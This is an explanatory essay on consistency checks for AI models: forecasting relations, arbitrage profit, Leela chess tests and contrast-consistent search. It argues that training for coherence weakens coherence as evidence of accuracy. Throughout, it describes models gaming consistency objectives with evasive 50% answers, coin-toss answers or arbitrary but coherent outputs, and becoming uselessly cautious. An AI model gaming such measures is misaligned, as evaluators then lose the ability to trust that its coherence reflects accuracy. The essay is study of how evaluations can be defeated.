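# Goodhart's law and consistency checks: what coherence shows after a model has been trained for it

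## Consistency checks and how they become training targets

A consistency check tests whether an AI model's answers to related questions agree with one another. If a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50%, at least one number is wrong, and anyone can see this without waiting to find out whether it rains. Researchers use such checks on questions whose answers they cannot look up. Developers can also train a model to pass them, but this raises the problem known in economics as Goodhart's law.

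Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and seen them break down, and the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", dates from 1997, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). Agreement between a model's answers is a measure of this kind. True answers agree, but so do many false ones, so a model trained to agree with itself may learn to give consistent answers that are false.

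### Answers nobody can mark

The usual way to test a model is to compare its answers with an answer key, which has to be written by someone who knows better than the model. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) studied cases where no such person exists. For example, a chess engine can prove stronger than every human by playing, but when it gives Black a 68% chance of winning from some position, no grandmaster knows enough to correct the figure. Forecasts are also hard to check because the events haven't happened yet, and bail decisions are hard to check because a court that jails a suspect never learns whether that suspect would have offended again.

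Their way round this is to stop marking single answers and look at several together. A consistency relation is a rule which says that if several questions are related in a given way, their true answers must be related in a given way. Fluri and his co-authors write it with two conditions, P and Q, both simple enough for a human to verify. P concerns the questions and Q concerns the answers. Whenever P holds of the questions, Q must hold of the correct answers, whatever those turn out to be. A model f is consistent with the rule if, for all questions x₁, x₂ and so on,

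P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Suppose a model gives a 50% probability to "Argentina will win the 2026 FIFA World Cup". A team cannot win the cup without surviving the group stage, so the model must give at least 50% to Argentina surviving it. Here P is the fact that the first event implies the second, and Q is the requirement that the second probability be at least as high as the first. If the model answered 50% and 40%, we could tell it had made a mistake without knowing how good Argentina are.

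The same scheme applies to questions that don't involve probability rules. In a chess position without pawns or castling, orientation makes no difference, so P can be that one board is a rotation of another and Q that the two evaluations match. Fluri and colleagues ran checks like this on Leela Chess Zero, an engine far beyond human strength, and found positions where rotating or mirroring the board shifted the estimated winning chances by as much as 69%. Such large inconsistencies were rare. Across 400,000 positions with only one legal move, playing it changed the evaluation by more than 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, in just 0.4% of cases. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chatbot model, to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but then granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

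### Failing proves an error, passing proves nothing

True answers always satisfy Q, so if a model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong. With probabilities, a forecast of 50% can be sensible even if the event then fails to happen. A violation there shows that no single view of the world, even a badly informed one, could produce those numbers together.

This inference holds regardless of how the model produced its answers. Even if a developer has trained the model to satisfy the relation, a later violation still shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, though not which one.

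The inference depends on the questions actually being related in the stated way. Fluri and colleagues used a language model to write some of their paraphrases, and although they checked these by hand, they concede that they may have missed one that describes a slightly different event. Randomness could also cause disagreements, since language models can give different answers to the same question. But when the researchers asked the model an identical question four times, the variation accounted for less than a fifth of the large disagreements they had found between paraphrases.

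We learn much less from a pass than from a failure. Argentina lost the final 1–0 to Spain, according to PBS News' *PHOTOS* (2026), so the right answers to the two World Cup questions were "no" for winning and "yes" for surviving the group. A model that gave Argentina a 90% chance of winning and a 95% chance of surviving the group would have passed the check despite a very bad forecast of the winner. A model that gave 5% and 6% would also have passed, despite a very bad forecast of the group stage. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, in which a forecaster is certain that every stock price will rise by precisely 150%. Nobody should rely on these forecasts, but they are perfectly coherent, so no consistency check will reject them.

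A single counter-example is also enough to show that a model is inconsistent, but proving that it is consistent would require checking every group of questions to which the relation applies. Software testers know this problem well, since they may find no bugs because they looked in the wrong places.

### Ten relations between forecasts

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed set of checks for forecasting. The researchers collected yes-or-no questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. A language model combined these into groups of related questions, and a second pass removed groups that did not fit the intended relation. The researchers then asked the forecaster each question separately, so that it could not adjust its answers to fit one another.

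The benchmark has ten relations. In the table, A, B and C are events, Pr(A) is the probability the model outputs for A, and Pr(B | A) is the probability it outputs for B given that A happens.

| Relation | Questions in the group | What the stated probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; the same event in other words | The two probabilities are equal |
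| Consequence | A; B, where A implies B | Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) |
| And-or | A; B; A and B; A or B | Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B) |
| And | A; B; A and B | Pr(A and B) is at most the smaller of Pr(A) and Pr(B), and at least Pr(A) + Pr(B) − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) |
| Or | A; B; A or B | Pr(A or B) is at least the larger of Pr(A) and Pr(B), and at most their sum (or 1, if the sum is larger) |
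| But | A; B but not A; A or B | Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B but not A) |
| Conditional | A; B given A; A and B | Pr(A) × Pr(B \| A) = Pr(A and B) |
| Double conditional | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | Pr(A) × Pr(B \| A) × Pr(C \| A and B) = Pr(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | Pr(A) = Pr(A \| B) × Pr(B) + Pr(A \| not B) × (1 − Pr(B)) |

The World Cup example is a case of the consequence relation. Under the "and" relation, if two events have probabilities of 70% and 60%, the probability that both happen must be at least 30%, because the two add up to 130%, and at most 60%, the probability of the less likely event. Expected evidence, the least obvious of the ten, requires today's forecast to equal the average of the forecasts one would make after learning that B is true and after learning that B is false, weighted by how likely each is.

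Seven of the relations are equations. The other three (consequence, "and" and "or") are less strict because they only set limits, and a careless forecaster can stay within wide limits by luck.

### Arbitrage profit

Almost no forecaster's probabilities add up exactly. An election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next can still be useful, so researchers need to know how large a violation is. They use a measure from betting called the arbitrage profit, which is the largest gain a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's stated probabilities. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent, meaning that they fit some probability distribution, if and only if nobody who bets at those odds can guarantee a profit. The arbitrage profit is therefore zero when the probabilities are coherent.

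Paleka and colleagues treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market, which moves its prices as people trade. If the prices were fixed, a bettor could repeat a winning set of bets forever and make infinite profit. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it does not. The bettor picks the new prices that maximize the worst-case profit.

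Suppose a model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. Both prices are too high together, so the bettor pushes them down to about 0.45 and 0.55, the point at which the profit is the same whether or not the event occurs. For negation the guaranteed profit has an exact formula:

profit = −2 log( √( Pr(A) × (1 − Pr(not A)) ) + √( (1 − Pr(A)) × Pr(not A) ) )

With the two forecasts put in, this is

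−2 log( √(0.5 × 0.4) + √(0.5 × 0.6) ) = −2 log(0.447 + 0.548) ≈ 0.01

Paleka's team set the threshold for failing a check at 0.01. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 for an event and its negation yield a profit of about 0.0001, so they pass. The penalty for a given gap is larger near the ends of the scale. The pairs 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.89 and 0.01, both miss a total of one by 0.1, but the second yields a profit of about 0.057, more than five times that of the first. At the 0.01 threshold, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks built from prediction-site questions.

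Andrews and Sarkar instead measure the guaranteed profit per unit of total stake at fixed prices. On this scale the pair 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.05, because the bettor sells half a unit of each bet, collects 0.55 and pays out 0.5 whichever way the event goes. The two papers use different scales, so their figures cannot be compared directly.

Their method is also broader, because it looks for a profitable set of bets across all the events in a collection at once. A model has local coherence if its answers agree within every small group of questions tested, and global coherence, a stronger property, if all its answers together fit a single probability distribution over possible worlds. Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models about the next day's movement of stocks, with 14 overlapping events for each stock. Average profit ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, to about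 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. None of the models was fully coherent, including much newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

### Turning the check into a training signal

None of these calculations uses the right answer. A developer can therefore generate as many groups of questions as the budget allows and score the model on all of them without labels, which makes the score a tempting training target. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) describes how to convert logical rules such as symmetry and transitivity into terms in the loss, the number that training reduces. The method weights each rule's term and adds it to the ordinary loss for wrong answers on labelled examples.

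Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put such methods into one general form. They define a score φ for a group of questions and the model's answers to them. In the simplest version φ is 0 if the answers obey the relation and −1 if they break it. The consistency objective is the average of this score over the answers that the model produces:

E[ φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) ]

Here the x's are the questions, the y's are the answers and E stands for the average. A developer can use the score as a penalty added to the ordinary training objective:

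maximise L(θ) + λ E[φ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, L(θ) measures how well the model does at its ordinary task, and λ sets how heavily contradictions are penalized. Since φ is never above zero, the second term can only lower the total. With λ at 2 and violations in a tenth of the groups, it lowers the total by 0.2.

A stricter option is a hard constraint, where the developer maximises L(θ) subject to E[φ] = 0, which allows no violations. Ordinary training adjusts a model in small steps along a slope, and a hard constraint usually has no slope to follow. Pres and colleagues note that in practice developers impose it when the model is already in use, by discarding answers that break the rule.

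The score φ can also serve directly as the reward for a group of answers in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. A related but simpler method is to have the model answer many groups of questions, keep the groups whose answers agree, and train the model to imitate those answers.

Arbitrage profit fits the same scheme and has the advantage of being graded, so a model is rewarded for making a large contradiction smaller. Andrews (2026) proposes the guaranteed betting loss as a penalty in *Revealed Rationality*, and Andrews and Sarkar suggest using it in a reward for whole sets of answers.

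All of these signals push a model towards agreement between its answers, regardless of what those answers are. The penalty on the earlier forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 disappears if the model moves to 0.45 and 0.55, but it also disappears at 0.99 and 0.01, or at 0.01 and 0.99. *Self-CTRL* (2026) has the same feature. This training method rewards a language model when its description of its own behaviour predicts what it does. If a model claims to refuse certain requests and then complies with them, training can remove the mismatch by making it refuse or by loosening the claim.

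Pres and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency may avoid contradiction by becoming so cautious that its answers are useless. They recommend combining consistency training with an ordinary objective that rewards helpful and specific answers. Andrews likewise wants the penalty only as a supplement, because coherent beliefs "could be arbitrary". This advice is sensible, but it helps least on questions nobody can mark, where consistency checks are most needed, because the ordinary objective has no correct answers there to pull the model towards the truth.

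### Trained and held-out relations

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the real goal, from a strong version, in which it harms that goal. In their analysis, which version applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. For consistency, the weak version would be a model that contradicts itself less but is no more accurate than before, and the strong version would be a model that loses correct answers because they conflicted with its mistakes.

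Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models tend to forecast better, which made consistency look like a promising stand-in for accuracy. But when they patched a forecaster to make it more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve. They concluded that a learning model could "Goodhart" the consistency measure in their own benchmark if developers trained on it. As a possible defence, they suggest a second, adversarial AI system that keeps generating checks it predicts the first will fail.

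An adversary would still be working through a finite list of relations. Fluri and colleagues had pointed out that developers can train and test only against particular relations, not against consistency in general. That makes it important to keep track of which relations were used in training. A trained relation is a consistency relation that the developer trained the model to satisfy, by penalising violations or rewarding satisfaction. A held-out relation is one that the developer kept out of training and uses only for testing.

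For example, a developer might train a model on negation and paraphrase checks and hold out checks of the conditional relation. If the model then passes negation checks, the training alone may explain it. Direct practice cannot explain a pass on the conditional checks, but better knowledge of the world is only one of the other possible explanations.

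## Why agreement between answers can indicate accuracy, and how training weakens that

When researchers compare models, the more coherent ones are usually more accurate too, although coherent answers can all be wrong. The natural explanation is that coherence and accuracy both come from a good representation of the world. Training a model to be coherent undermines this explanation, because the training can make its answers more coherent without improving that representation.

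### From coherence to accuracy

The argument has three premises. A model that answers every question from one good picture of the world will mostly be accurate. It will also mostly agree with itself, because its answers come from the same picture and true answers never contradict one another. A model without such a picture has to guess at each question separately, and its guesses will often conflict. If these premises hold, coherence is more common among accurate models than among inaccurate ones, so learning that a model is coherent should make us more confident that it is accurate.

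None of the premises is certain. A model might get most questions right from scattered memorised facts but make mistakes when a question is worded unusually. It might also answer every question from the same mistaken picture of the world, so its answers would agree with each other but be wrong.

How much a pass should move us depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a pass is if the model is accurate than if it is not. Bayes' theorem tells us to multiply the odds by this ratio:

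odds after a pass = odds before × Pr(pass | accurate) / Pr(pass | inaccurate)

Suppose accurate models pass a check 90% of the time and inaccurate ones 30% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so someone who gave the model a 50% chance of being accurate should now give it 75%. A failure would move them further, to 12.5%, because accurate models fail 10% of the time and inaccurate ones 70%, a likelihood ratio of 1/7. These rates are made up, but the reasoning works for any two rates that differ.

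Agreement is also linked to accuracy more directly, without a common cause, because a contradiction is itself a kind of error. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. If a model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, its Brier score on the two questions is 0.305 if the event happens and 0.205 if it doesn't. With 0.45 and 0.55 instead, the scores would be 0.3025 and 0.2025, which is better by 0.0025 either way. An incoherent forecaster therefore always loses some accuracy. The loss grows with the square of the gap between the two probabilities' sum and 1, so it is small unless the contradiction is large.

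### Correlations across models

Andrews and Sarkar found the closest match between coherence and accuracy in their stock-market study. They gave each of the fifteen models 60 days of a stock's returns without its name, and asked each question in a fresh session. The sample covered 100 stock-date pairs from August to December 2025. Ranking the models by arbitrage profit and by Brier score gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical orders).

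But the models hardly differed in accuracy. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and only 32 in Brier score, so chance could explain much of the accuracy ranking.

The direct link must also explain some of the correlation. Arbitrage profit, as Andrews and Sarkar measure it, equals the largest difference on any one event between the model's answers and the nearest coherent set. Mistral Small 3.2 had an average profit of about 0.2, so on average at least one of its 14 answers would have to move by 0.2 or more to make the set coherent. That alone worsens its Brier score by at least 0.003 however the stocks move, compared with a range of only 0.019 across all fifteen models.

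Memorization is another possible explanation. Andrews and Sarkar point out that several of the models were trained on data from after the dates in the sample. A model that had memorized what the stocks did would be accurate and perfectly coherent, but this wouldn't help it predict events that haven't happened yet.

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.85 for nine forecasting agents, which are language models that read dozens of web pages before they answer. FutureSearch gave the agents 1,430 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes it already knew, and let them search only a frozen copy of the web. The company sells forecasting, so it has a commercial interest in a quick way to grade forecasters.

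FutureSearch's measure covers plausibility as well as logic. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that Russia invades Austria. These forecasts are logically consistent, but they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is a 7-in-8 chance that it invades Austria, which is implausible. A reviewing model changes the forecasts to remove such oddities, and the score is the average change per question, in percentage points. The agent built on Claude Opus 5, the most accurate of the nine, scored 0.96, and the one built on Claude Sonnet 5, the least accurate, scored 2.04.

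A drawback of the wider measure is that it depends on the reviewing model's own estimates of what is plausible, such as that Austria is an unlikely target. If those estimates are good, agents whose answers conflict with them will tend to be less accurate, however well their answers fit together. The correlation of 0.85 may therefore partly reflect agreement with a competent reviewer. The changes improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, four of them by a statistically significant amount, but good estimates from the reviewer would also produce such improvements.

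The earlier results of Paleka and colleagues are more mixed. They compared about a dozen forecasters built on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They left out any forecaster with a worse Brier score than always answering 50% would get, because including those would have inflated the correlation. The table gives the correlation between arbitrage profit and Brier score for each relation. A positive number means more coherent forecasters were more accurate.

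| Relation | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

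The conditional relation did best, at 0.92 on the prediction-site questions, and it remained strong on the news questions. Negation fell from 0.60 to −0.36 between the two sets. With so few forecasters, −0.36 could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that forecasters who respect negation are worse. But a good score on negation, the simplest relation, did not indicate accuracy on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues suggest that relations about updating on evidence best indicate accuracy. The two conditional relations fit this, but expected evidence, which is also about updating, does not.

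They also concede that better models tend to be better at everything, including coherence and forecasting. They correlated the Brier scores with error rates on the college-level questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The correlations were 0.55 for the prediction-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for incoherence across all ten relations together. A second measure of incoherence, based on a statistical test, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

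General ability is the kind of common cause the argument needs, so this caveat doesn't refute the argument, but it does limit how useful coherence is in practice. Someone who knows nothing about a model learns a lot from its coherence score, but they would learn much less if they already knew it was one of the strongest models available, because that knowledge already includes most of the same evidence.

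Accuracy can also come without coherence. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 simple logic questions and four reformulations of each. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. If it had been equally accurate on every version and its mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 95%. Gu and Chen call the 60.3% "consistency", although their measure also requires the answers to be correct. The difference hardly matters here, because a model that gets the original right and a reformulation wrong has contradicted itself.

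Most of the failures came from logical changes. The model correctly answered 98.7% of the questions that Gu and Chen put into the passive voice, but only 72.4% of those where they replaced a rule with its contrapositive, for example changing "if it is raining, the ground is wet" to "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". GPT-5.4, with the same 98.9% on the original questions, got all five versions right in 86.6% of cases, and the older o4-mini did so in 96.9%. A model can evidently score highly on ordinary wording without having a single underlying picture from which it derives its answers to every version.

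### What training does to the likelihood ratio

These studies measured coherence in existing models, and none of them trained a model on the relations and then measured the correlation again. If a developer penalises incoherence, a model can also pass the check by adjusting its answers to each other without learning anything about their subject. Its coherence is then no longer evidence that the answers are accurate.

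Suppose that after training, accurate models pass 98% of the time and inaccurate ones 95%. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.03, so a pass raises a 50% chance that the model is accurate to only 51%. Even if the checks were independent, it would take 36 passes in a row to provide as much evidence as a single pass did before. A failure also tells us less about the model as a whole, lowering the 50% to 29% instead of 12.5%, although it still proves that one of the answers in that group is wrong.

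A tester with thousands of groups of questions could easily tell a rate of 98% from one of 95%, but would also need to know which rate goes with accuracy. Training changes both rates by an amount that depends on how heavily and for how long the developer penalised contradictions. To find the new rates, the tester would need similarly trained models whose accuracy on such questions is already known, and no such models exist for questions that nobody can mark.

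FutureSearch argues for trusting coherence because a forecaster can only be coherent and wrong by giving answers that each look defensible but are all wrong in a coordinated direction, which takes effort. This is reasonable for models that haven't been pushed towards agreement. But consistency training rewards coordination between answers, so a trained model may not need luck to give wrong answers that agree.

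Training could instead make a model coherent by making it more accurate, if learning more about the world were the easiest way for it to stop contradicting itself. In the example, the pass rates would stay at 90% for accurate models and 30% for inaccurate ones, but more models would be accurate. If half of the inaccurate models became accurate, the chance that a model is accurate would rise from 50% to 75% before any test, and a pass would raise it to 90%. But this outcome can't be assumed, because the patched forecaster that Paleka and colleagues built became more consistent without becoming reliably more accurate.

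A developer can weaken a measure without training on it. FutureSearch is making its consistency score a regular part of its evaluations. If a company keeps the changes to its agents that raise such a score, it is optimising the score, though more slowly than training would.

### Witnesses who have conferred

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem with witnesses. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) gives the example of three dubious witnesses to a robbery. One puts John at the scene, another says he has a gun, and the third says he paid a large sum into his bank account soon afterwards. Each report is weak evidence alone, but together they make a strong case against John. Olsson also notes that a well-written novel can be more coherent than reality, so coherence alone can't show that an account is true.

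If the second witness merely asked the first what to say, their agreement is worthless. The philosopher Michael Huemer gives the exact condition in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*. Let A be the claim, and let W₁ and W₂ stand for the first and second witness asserting it. Agreement supports A beyond what the first witness had already contributed only if

Pr(W₂ | W₁, A) > Pr(W₂ | W₁, not A)

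Once the first witness has asserted a claim, the second witness's agreement is further evidence for it only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A witness who copies the first is certain to agree in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. Training for consistency pushes a model's answers in this direction, since it makes them agree whether or not they are true.

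Even independent witnesses can agree without making a claim more probable. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis held that agreement can amplify existing credibility but cannot create it. Suppose two independent witnesses assert a claim A. The second witness's assertion, W₂, multiplies the odds of A by Pr(W₂ | A) / Pr(W₂ | not A). If each witness is equally likely to assert A whether it is true or false, this fraction is 1, and even twenty such witnesses leave the odds unchanged. If each is slightly reliable, asserting A 60% of the time when it is true and 40% when it is false, one witness raises a 50% probability to 60%, and two raise it to 69%.

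Huemer, Olsson, and Bovens and Hartmann proved more general results of this kind, which philosophers call the impossibility theorems. Poston (2021) writes in *Coherence & Confirmation* that people take them to show that each report must support the claim on its own before agreement between reports can add anything. According to one version, no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even with other things equal. So before we count agreement between an AI model's answers as evidence of accuracy, we need some other reason to think that the individual answers track the truth.

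Defenders of coherence reject some of the assumptions behind the theorems. Duddy (2013) shows in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* that the results do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Suppose two witnesses both name Steve, and both mention unprompted that he dropped a green umbrella. Two people inventing their stories separately would hardly ever pick the same detail, so the match suggests that they saw the same event. This reply is convincing for witnesses who have not met, but witnesses who rehearsed their story together may have agreed on the umbrella too. A tester would have to ask them about something they didn't think to rehearse, which is the idea behind held-out relations.

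Answers from one language model are like repeated testimony from a single witness, and Huemer remarks that a witness gains no support by saying the same thing twice. Asking each question in a separate session prevents one answer from influencing another, but it can't remove an error in the model itself, which is present in every session.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one query, the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B's answers fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. The combined query added no information about the stock, so a tester who looked only at coherence might have mistaken the improvement for better knowledge. Consistency training can have a similar effect before testing, by changing the model so that even its answers in separate sessions match.

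### The chess engine Leela

Leela Chess Zero shows how much coherence can arise without training for it. Leela learns from games it plays against itself. *Convolutional Neural Networks with Specific Kernels for Computer Chess* (Goudet, Joshi and Cazenave) describes its training targets as the probabilities of the possible moves and the chances of a win, draw or loss. Neither target penalises the network for evaluating two equivalent positions differently.

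Fluri and colleagues tested two other relations besides rotated boards and positions with only one legal move. The evaluation should stay the same after the move Leela recommends, and also if White and Black swap their entire set-ups along with the turn to move. The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations that should match differed by more than a given amount, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

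| Relation | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Leela is mostly coherent, even on relations that played no part in its training, and the obvious explanation is that it learned to play well. When the researchers let Leela examine 3,200 positions before each evaluation instead of 400, it played better and its consistency failures became 3 to 6.6 times rarer. This fits the idea of a common cause, though only within one engine. Fluri and colleagues also tested another engine, Stockfish, and concluded that a stronger engine is not necessarily more consistent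 when the designs differ.

The remaining failures can be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it put the chance at 0%, because White could now force mate.

The rates also depend on how the tester picks positions. The first row of the table comes from randomly generated boards, which look unlike most positions in Leela's games, and it counts the largest difference among seven rotations and reflections. Fluri and colleagues also searched deliberately for failures, starting with 1,000 random boards. They kept the boards on which Leela's evaluation changed most under a half-turn, recombined and altered them, and repeated this for up to 20 generations. With Leela examining 1,600 positions per evaluation, between 0.2% and 0.5% of the boards found this way showed a difference above 0.5, compared with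 0.05% of random boards.

Swapping White and Black almost never causes a failure because of how Leela receives a position. Its network takes 112 eight-by-eight grids of numbers as input. The first six grids hold the pieces of the player to move and the next six hold the opponent's, according to Goudet and colleagues. *UniMaia* (2026), which describes a chess model built on Leela's networks, adds that the player to move always appears at the bottom of the board. The software library lczerolens, which is used to work with these networks, does this by flipping the board on Black's turn.

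If White and Black swap set-ups and the turn passes to the other side, the network therefore receives the same pieces on the same squares as before. Only one grid changes, the one that Leela's encoding fills with ones when Black is to move and zeros when White is, which may be why the relation occasionally fails. Even a network that had learned nothing about chess should pass this check most of the time. Accurate and inaccurate networks pass at nearly the same rate, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it is after heavy training. A tester who didn't know about the encoding might mistake the last row of the table for Leela's most impressive result, although it depends the least on what Leela has learned about chess.

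## Wrong answers that satisfy every trained relation

A consistency loss rewards only agreement, so a great many wrong answers can get a perfect score, and some of them take hardly any skill to produce.

### Fifty percent to everything

The simplest strategy is to answer 50% to every question. Such answers are evasive, meaning they avoid contradiction by giving little information. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster using this strategy passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. It also passes the checks for four more of their ten relations. The last column of the table gives the arbitrage profit, and a profit of 0.01 or more counts as a failure.

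| Relation | With every answer at 0.5 | Result | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Pass | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass | 0 |
| Consequence | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass | 0 |
| And-or | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 | Pass | 0 |
| And | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass | 0 |
| Or | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | Pass | 0 |
| But | 0.5 should equal 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Fail | 0.170 |
| Conditional | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 should equal 0.5 | Fail | 0.069 |
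| Double conditional | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 should equal 0.5 | Fail | 0.185 |
| Expected evidence | 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 | Pass | 0 |

For the conditional relation, Paleka and colleagues derive an exact formula:

profit = −2 log( √( Pr(A) × Pr(B | A) × Pr(A and B) ) + √( (1 − Pr(A) × Pr(B | A)) × (1 − Pr(A and B)) ) )

With 0.5 everywhere this is

−2 log( √0.125 + √0.375 ) = −2 log(0.354 + 0.612) ≈ 0.069

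The bettor earns this profit by raising the price of A to 0.577 and the price of "B given A" to 0.634, and lowering the price of "A and B" to 0.366. The profit is then the same in every outcome. The other two figures come from the same kind of betting problem.

If a developer trains only on the seven relations that hold, a model can reach a perfect score without forecasting. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reports that some training runs ended this way, with every answer near 50%.

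Training on the other three relations as well would rule out this evasion, but a slightly more elaborate one satisfies all ten relations in the table exactly. Suppose a model treats every basic event as an independent toss of a fair coin. It answers 50% for A, for B and for "B given A", 25% for "A and B" and for "B but not A", and 75% for "A or B". For three events together it answers 12.5%. The model has to recognise words like "and" and "given", but it needs no knowledge of the events. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would struggle to satisfy many different checks without a consistent model of the world. The coin-toss answers do come from such a model, one in which all basic events are independent.

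A model that answers 50% to everything fails consistency checks when events are connected in ways that the wording doesn't reveal. For example, it would give each of the 48 teams in the 2026 World Cup a 50% chance of winning, for a total of 2,400%. The wider search by Andrews and Sarkar is good at finding this kind of error. They built their 14 events per stock from four ranges, exactly one of which must contain the next day's return. A bettor could sell this model a quarter of a unit on each range, collect 0.5 in total and pay out 0.25. The profit of 0.25 per unit staked is higher than a bettor could make against the least coherent of their fifteen models.

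### Confident but arbitrary answers

Evasive answers are at least easy to notice, and a developer can add a penalty for hesitating. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did this in a method called contrast-consistent search. The method leaves the language model itself unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers give the model two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each text is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

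loss = [ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes violations of the negation relation. If p⁺ and p⁻ are both 0.5, this term is zero, but the second term is 0.25. At 0.9 and 0.1, the second term falls to 0.01, and at 1 and 0 the whole loss is zero. The second term would not be enough alone, because a probe could bring it to zero by answering 0 to both texts.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with the correct labels. But the loss is also zero when the probe gives the opposite answer, 0 and 1. A probe that is always wrong therefore has the same loss as one that is always right, so Burns and colleagues counted whichever labelling scored better. They suggest that conjunctions could show which group is true without labels. If the probe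 puts two statements in opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so "both are true" must belong to the false group.

Conjunctions would distinguish answers that are all right from answers that are all wrong, but most sets of answers that pass the consistency check are partly right and partly wrong. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions reaches the lowest possible loss. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, even one unrelated to the truth, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is 0. With 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules, and the one that gives the true answers has the same loss as all the others.

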